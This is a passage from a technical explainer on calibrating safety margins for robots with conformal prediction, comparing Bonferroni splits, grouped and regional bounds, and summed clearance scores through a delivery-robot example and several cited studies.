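The 85% also covers only the detector. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position, and on the real robot the planner allowed for only a limited error in the dynamics. If either assumption could fail, part of the allowed miss rate would have to be set aside for that failure, as for any other component.

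### After one component changes

Makers replace components more often than whole robots, so it matters how much of the old calibration remains valid. The table assumes that replacing a component doesn't change how the robot drives or how everyone reacts to it.

| What changes | Bonferroni split | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian predictor | New pedestrian bound | New pedestrian errors for every run, then a new threshold |
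| Dynamics model | New velocity bound | New velocity errors for every run, then a new threshold |
| Camera network | New camera and pedestrian bounds | New camera and pedestrian errors for every run, then a new threshold |

Replacing the camera network changes two rows of errors, its own and the predictor's, because the predictor uses the camera network's output. In a Bonferroni split, the bounds for the other components do not change.

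When a component is replaced, the joint threshold has to be recomputed, but this doesn't always require new runs. If the makers stored the raw sensor data and the reference measurements, they can run the new component on the old recordings, substitute its errors for the old component's, and take the maximum again. If they stored only the maximum error from each run, they need new runs, because they can't recover the individual errors from the maximum.

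Suppose a new predictor halves every pedestrian error in the earlier example with 29 runs, and the scales stay the same. The three highest scores are now 2.8, 2.1 and 1.8, so the threshold falls from 2.2 to 1.8 and the required clearance from 0.88 m to 0.72 m. The camera bound shrinks from 0.22 m to 0.18 m, although the camera hasn't changed. Under the Bonferroni split, only the pedestrian bound changes, from 0.80 m to 0.40 m, and the clearance falls from 1.17 m to 0.77 m.

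A worse predictor could also widen the camera bound, and a supplier that had promised 0.22 m for it would then have to explain a change it did not cause.

The new component must not have been trained on the old runs, and the makers must not use those runs to pick the best of several candidates unless they split the allowed miss rate among the candidates beforehand. If they have ten candidate predictors, for example, they can calibrate a joint threshold for each one at a miss rate of 0.005. By the union bound, the total stays within 0.05 whichever they choose. With 500 runs, each candidate's threshold is its second-largest score.

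Old recordings can't be reused when the new component changes how the robot drives, because people may react differently and the camera may see the yard from positions that no old run contains. Both methods then need new runs. The bound of Dixit and colleagues avoids this problem for static obstacles, as long as the planner keeps to the sampled configurations. It doesn't avoid the problem for pedestrians, because sampling more camera positions doesn't capture how they react to the robot.

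Smaller changes can also require recalibration. Jahanshahi and Chen point out that changing the sampling interval means recalibrating on the new time grid, even if the vehicle and its estimator stay the same. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim and colleagues require the whole prediction procedure and its scales to stay fixed from calibration to testing, so if they updated the vision-language model, they would lose the guarantee until they recalibrated.

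When coverage falls in service, joint records help a team find the cause. According to *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, ΔR₁ typically rises when the inputs to the first stage change, and R₂ rises when the second stage no longer fits the data. A team that has stored the sensor data, the true tracks and the later paths can compute both and retrain only the stage that needs it.

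## Grouped bounds and scoring the combined effect

The delivery robot's makers can sort the errors into groups, calibrate one maximum score for each group, and divide the miss rate among the groups. This is a middle option between separate bounds for every error and one score for all of them. It requires joint data only within each group, so errors from separate recordings can go into different groups.

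### A maximum within each group

Let S_g be the largest scaled error in group g on a run, and let q_g be its conformal threshold at miss rate α_g. A bound fails only if its group's score exceeds the group's threshold, so

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{at least one bound fails})&\le\sum_g P(S_g>q_g)\\&\le\sum_g\alpha_g=\alpha .\end{aligned}$$

The robot has 60 errors to bound, one for each of three components at each of 20 steps. A Bonferroni split among them requires at least 1,199 runs. If the makers instead bound each component's maximum error over the 20 steps, only three groups remain, and the minimum falls to 3/0.05 − 1 = 59 runs. This grouping requires no extra equipment, because any recording of a component already covers all the steps. It also avoids the large waste of a union bound over time steps, as described earlier.

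The makers may also have recorded the camera and pedestrian errors together in the yard but measured the dynamics model on a test track. That makes two groups, and each needs at least 39 runs.

In the earlier example with 29 runs and a total miss rate of 0.1, the makers have three places in the sorted lists to distribute. Suppose they decide in advance to give two to the camera and pedestrian group and one to the dynamics model. The group's threshold is then its second-highest score, 2.8 from run 21, and the velocity bound is the largest recorded velocity error.

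| Scheme | Camera | Dynamics | Pedestrian | Required clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate bounds | 0.28 m | 0.09 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.17 m |
| Camera and pedestrian grouped | 0.28 m | 0.09 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.07 m |
| One score for all three | 0.22 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.88 m |

When the data allow more than one grouping, errors that tend to be large at the same time should go in the same group, because the union bound overcounts only the overlap between groups. It also helps to group errors that change together. A new camera network changes both the camera errors and the pedestrian errors, so if those two share a group, the makers recompute one threshold and keep the existing velocity bound.

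### Bounds for regions of the state space

A group can also consist of the errors from one part of the state space. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and calibrate a perception bound for each. A run's score in a box is the largest perception error at any step the machine spends there, across all visits. The boxes' miss rates sum to α.

The right error bound depends on the machine's true state, which is known only approximately. Reachability analysis therefore tracks every state the machine could be in. If that set touches two regions, the analysis splits it into branches, each with its own error bound.

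More regions can follow the pattern of errors more closely, but each region then gets a smaller share of the miss rate. Waite and colleagues describe this trade-off in an earlier version of the method, which gives every region an equal share. Geng and colleagues search for the cuts and the shares together with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 1,000 random partitions and give the regions in each one equal shares.
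2. Keep the better half.
3. Refill the population by combining the cuts and shares of two surviving partitions at a time, and change some of them at random.
4. Repeat for 100 generations.

A partition does well if its bounds are small both in regions where runs spend many steps and early in the run, when uncertainty has the most steps left to build up. One study multiplies a bound's weight by 0.9 at each step, so a bound at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as the same bound at the start.

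The final bounds do use fresh runs. In a study of a simulated "mountain car", Geng and colleagues chose the cuts and shares on 500 runs and set the bounds on another 1,500. In a study of a one-tenth-scale racing car, they used 1,000 runs for each purpose. They kept another 2,000 runs for testing in each study.

The mountain car has a weak engine, so it must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates its position from blurred images. The racing car steers round a corner using laser range measurements. The table compares the smallest reachable sets from the regional method with those from Cleaveland and colleagues' time-weighted maximum, at a miss rate of 0.05. Size is the sum of interval widths over all steps for the mountain car and the total area for the racing car.

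| | Mountain car, regions | Mountain car, time weights | Racing car, regions | Racing car, time weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Coverage on test runs | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, regional bounds made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long. The method needed at least four regions to produce smaller sets than time weighting did. With two regions, even its better result was 72% larger than the best time-weighted result.

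The choice of regions mattered much more than the choice of shares. The best mountain-car result used seven regions with equal shares, and unequal shares gave almost the same size (4.362). Across the different numbers of regions, unequal shares reduced the size by at most 3.5%.

The racing-car difference of 0.5% is too small to matter much. Geng and colleagues limited the verifier to 300 branches per step and merged similar branches to stay within the limit. Lowering the limit to 100 enlarged the sets by 6%, over ten times the difference between the two methods. The verified distance from the walls improved somewhat more clearly, from 19.8 cm to 21.0 cm.

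These are the best of 12 regional settings in each study, compared with the best of three or four time-weighted ones. A team that deployed whichever setting gave the smallest reachable sets would be using the calibration runs to choose among them, which the guarantee doesn't account for. The team should instead use the optimization runs to fix the number of regions.

### How a union bound can beat a joint score

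The time-weighted maximum uses a single score for the whole run, so it avoids wasting miss rate on a union bound. However, each bound can depend only on the time step, while the perception errors in these studies depend mainly on the machine's location.

Suppose the delivery robot spends three steps in a dark archway, entering it anywhere from step 5 to step 13. A camera bound of 0.6 m is enough in the archway and 0.2 m is enough elsewhere. A bound based on time has to be about 0.6 m at every step from 5 to 15, because some runs are in the archway at each of those steps. If the bounds are based on region instead, each of the two gets half the miss rate. If halving the miss rate adds 0.02 m, as assumed earlier for the camera, the bounds are 0.62 m for the three steps in the archway and 0.22 m elsewhere.

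The union bound may also be nearly tight across regions. If every mountain-car run passed through all seven regions, each equal-share bound would be the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores, and the seven miss rates would sum to 4.7%. The measured joint miss rate was 4.8%, so failures in different regions can hardly have overlapped. For the racing car with nine equal shares, the same calculation gives 4.5%, but only 2.3% of test runs failed. The racing car's failures may have overlapped more, or many of its runs may never have entered some regions.

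Part of the allowed miss rate can go unused when some runs never enter a region, because Geng and colleagues calculate a region's scores from the runs that visit it. If only a tenth of runs enter a region, a bound that fails on 1% of those runs fails on 0.1% of all runs. A run cannot break a region's bound without entering the region, so giving a score of zero to runs that don't enter it would keep the guarantee and allow a smaller bound.

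A team could avoid a union bound over regions by dividing each region's error by its own scale and taking one maximum over all regions. The bounds would still depend on the state. Geng and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, using Cleaveland and colleagues' optimization to weight the regions.

### Charging missed pedestrians separately

The makers can account for missed pedestrians outside the score, as Guo and colleagues do in CoCoNav, instead of giving any run with a missed pedestrian an infinite score.

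For the pedestrians it tracks, CoCoNav uses a joint score, the square root of the sum of their squared prediction errors. No single pedestrian's error can be larger than this. The robot can then come too close to someone at a step only if the score exceeds its threshold, the robot isn't tracking a relevant pedestrian, or it has no action that it can certify. Counting these events over T steps gives

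$$\text{fraction of steps too close}\;\le\;\delta+r_T+\bar B+\bar N ,$$

where δ is the target miss rate, B̄ is the fraction of steps with an untracked pedestrian, N̄ is the fraction without a certified action, and r_T is a term that shrinks over time. With δ = 0.05, B̄ = 0.02 and N̄ = 0.03, the limit is 10% plus r_T.

This is a union bound on counts of steps instead of probabilities, so it limits a long-run average and doesn't give the probability that the next crossing is safe. It is also weak for short periods, because r_T shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log T. With a tuning constant of 0.1 in its formula, r_T is 20 percentage points after 20 steps, 2.6 after 1,000 and still 1.1 after a million.

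Guo and colleagues don't report B̄ or N̄ in their results tables, so readers can't tell from the tables how large the full limit was in the experiments. In their main comparison, which simulated crowds of four to 12 pedestrians, the robot collided in two of 90 trials. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the calibration ignores perception noise. If the robot tracks a pedestrian in the wrong place, that pedestrian doesn't count as missing, and the prediction error may look small because the robot compares its forecast with the same faulty track.

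The delivery robot's makers need a guarantee for each crossing, so they could reserve part of the miss rate for undetected pedestrians. To show with 95% confidence that such misses affect fewer than 1% of runs, they would need 299 independent test runs with no such misses.

### Calibrating the loss of clearance

The methods so far bound the errors separately and add the bounds to find the required clearance. But the robot collides only if the errors' *combined* effect is at least as large as the gap, and the makers can calibrate that effect directly.

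The score for each recorded run is the largest amount by which the planned clearance exceeded the actual clearance at any step. Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold q. If a planner always keeps more than q of planned clearance, and new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the robot avoids the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − α.

To see how much this can reduce the margin, suppose three errors act along the same line and each is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The total miss rate is 0.05, and the margin must cover a shift in either direction.

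- **Bonferroni split.** Each error gets a miss rate of 1/60, which requires a bound of 2.394. The margin is 3 × 2.394 = 7.18, however the errors depend on one another.
- **Maximum score.** If the errors are independent, each bound must hold with probability 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%. This requires a bound of 2.388 and a margin of 7.16. If the errors are always equal, they break their bounds together, so a bound of 1.960 is enough for each and the margin is 5.88.
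- **Summed score.** The sum of three independent errors has a standard deviation of √3, so the margin is 1.960 × √3 = 3.39. If the errors are always equal, the sum is three times one of them, and the margin is 3 × 1.960 = 5.88.

A mixed scheme could calibrate the sum of two errors and bound the third separately, with a miss rate of 0.025 for each part. The bound for one error is then 2.241. For independent errors, the margin is √2 × 2.241 + 2.241 = 5.41.

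| Method | Margin if errors are independent | Margin if errors are always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni split | 7.18 | 7.18 |
| Maximum score | 7.16 | 5.88 |
| Sum of two, third separate | 5.41 | 6.72 |
| Sum of all three | 3.39 | 5.88 |

The maximum score benefits from positive dependence, because fewer runs contain a failure when the bounds fail together. Independence helps the summed score, mostly because three large errors rarely occur at once and to a lesser extent because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the score added the *sizes* of the errors, so that nothing could cancel, the margin for independent errors would be about 4.3, still far below 7.16.

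The robot locates the pedestrian relative to its own estimated position, so a constant camera error of 0.2 m shifts both position estimates by the same amount and cancels out of the gap between them. Separate camera and pedestrian bounds would each allow for the 0.2 m, counting it twice.

Even without cancellation, the summed score never requires more clearance than the maximum score on the same calibration runs. If a run's maximum score is S, each scaled error is at most S, so together the errors reduce the clearance by at most S(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃), with the velocity scale converted to metres. This bound holds for every run, so it also holds between values at the same rank in the two sorted lists.

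In the 29-run example, the five listed runs have total errors of 0.99, 0.95, 0.72, 0.57 and 0.55 m. The other 24 runs each have a total of at most 1.7 × 0.40 = 0.68 m, so the third-highest total is 0.72 m, compared with 0.88 m for the maximum score and 1.17 m for the Bonferroni split. Adding the errors step by step could reduce the clearance further if the largest errors in a run occurred at different steps.

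### Sums of many errors

Scoring the sum reduces the margin more as the number of errors grows. For 20 independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, a Bonferroni split at 0.05 gives a total margin of about 60, while scoring the sum gives 8.8.

In *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration*, Luo and Zhou (2025) apply this idea to totals such as the cost of a route made up of many roads. They call a Bonferroni correction inefficient for this purpose. Their method treats each group of quantities as one data point and calibrates the absolute error of the group's total.

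Routes are difficult to handle because any of them may include roads whose true cost is unknown. Luo and Zhou randomly assign the roads outside the training set to a calibration half or a test half. The calibration roads and the test roads on a route then have the same distribution, so errors summed over the calibration roads can set the bound for the test roads. The proof requires that routes share no roads, and the guarantee weakens as they overlap.

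They tested the method on bike rentals, crime rates, the use of medical services, and road traffic in Anaheim and Chicago. The Bonferroni correction covered the true totals more often than intended, except in the crime data, where most groups had only one or two members. Among the methods with reliable coverage, theirs gave the narrowest intervals. Coverage fell slightly short in Anaheim's small road network, where routes overlap more.

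Luo and Zhou also warn that choosing the route with the lowest calibrated upper limit on cost undermines the guarantee. A robot's planner could cause the same problem by comparing many paths and favouring those whose clearance it overestimates. The robot's makers therefore have to score the paths that the planner chooses.

### What a combined score gives up

A summed score covers only the safety condition for which the makers calibrated it. If a second pedestrian walks on the robot's other side, an error that widens one gap may narrow the other, so a threshold for the first gap doesn't cover the second. The makers can have the score take the maximum over both gaps, but then they have to calibrate it again. A new controller can also invalidate the threshold by changing how the errors affect the clearance.

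The summed score also doesn't give a verifier useful bounds on the separate errors. In the example, a total of at most 0.72 m implies only that the camera error is at most 0.72 m, whereas the maximum score bounds it at 0.22 m. If errors can cancel, the total implies even less, because two very large errors in opposite directions can leave the gap unchanged. Reachability tools like the one Geng and colleagues use need a bound on the perception error itself to calculate how the controller reacts to it at each step.

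A combined score depends less on the planner when it includes many possible plans. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) treats each planning problem, with its own obstacles, starting point and goal, as one data point. The score is the largest distance between the path an approximate model predicts and the path the real system follows, over all steps and all command sequences that would solve the problem according to the model. The planner then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by the calibrated threshold, which covers whichever solution it chooses.

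Nobody can try every sequence, so Natraj and colleagues used ten per problem. All ten came from one type of planner, so the threshold could be too small for a planner that tends to produce different sequences.

The experiments used a simulated quadrotor with a learned dynamics model and random disturbances. The score covers both model error and disturbances without a separate bound for each. With 100 calibration problems and a target of 90%, every plan the planner found reached the goal without a collision. On the same problems, planning that treated the model as exact succeeded about 55% of the time. Even with a target of 30%, about 80% of the plans succeeded, which suggests that the worst-case margin is quite pessimistic. Higher targets made it harder to find a plan at all.

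The paper's distance covers the quadrotor's whole state, which mixes units of position, angle and velocity. An error in velocity can therefore enlarge the margin around obstacles even when the predicted position is accurate. Scaling the errors, or measuring position alone, could reduce the margin. The score also leaves out perception and moving agents because the method assumes known obstacles.

### Scoring clearance throughout a cave

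*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates clearance for drones that fly through caves and collapsed buildings. Its score is the predicted distance to the nearest surface minus the true distance, and only overestimates count as dangerous. The score is calculated for each voxel (a small cube of space), so the planner can use the resulting margin for any route through the space the sensors can observe.

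The score also determines the shape of the space the drone must avoid. A score based on distance to the nearest surface gives a layer of constant thickness that follows the walls. A box or other convex shape around the same obstacle also covers hollows where the drone could fly. On laser data from a real cave, with each shape calibrated to 90% coverage, Kim and Kim's layer left 10% more free area than a convex hull and 35% more than a box.

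They then simulated 50 flights with each shape through a model of the cave at several fog densities. The drone reached its goal without touching a wall on 49 flights with the layer, 35 with the convex hull and 27 with the box. All the flights used one cave and one planner, and coverage during flight was sometimes slightly below target, at about 87% to 92%.

Kim and Kim also tried a Bonferroni correction across two sensors, a laser scanner and a thermal camera, and got at least 97.6% coverage against a target of 90%. If each sensor had a miss rate of 5%, requiring both bounds to hold could give no more than about 95%. Coverage was probably higher because the combined method keeps the more cautious of the two margins, so only one margin needs to be large enough. If so, the sensors are redundant, and the miss rate doesn't need to be divided between them.

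The 90% target applies to each voxel, but a flight passes through many. A drone could meet the target and still have a dangerous overestimate somewhere on most flights. To guarantee a whole flight, the score would have to be the largest overestimate in any voxel the planner might use, and the margin would be larger. The guarantee would still not cover space the sensors cannot see or errors in how the drone follows its planned path.
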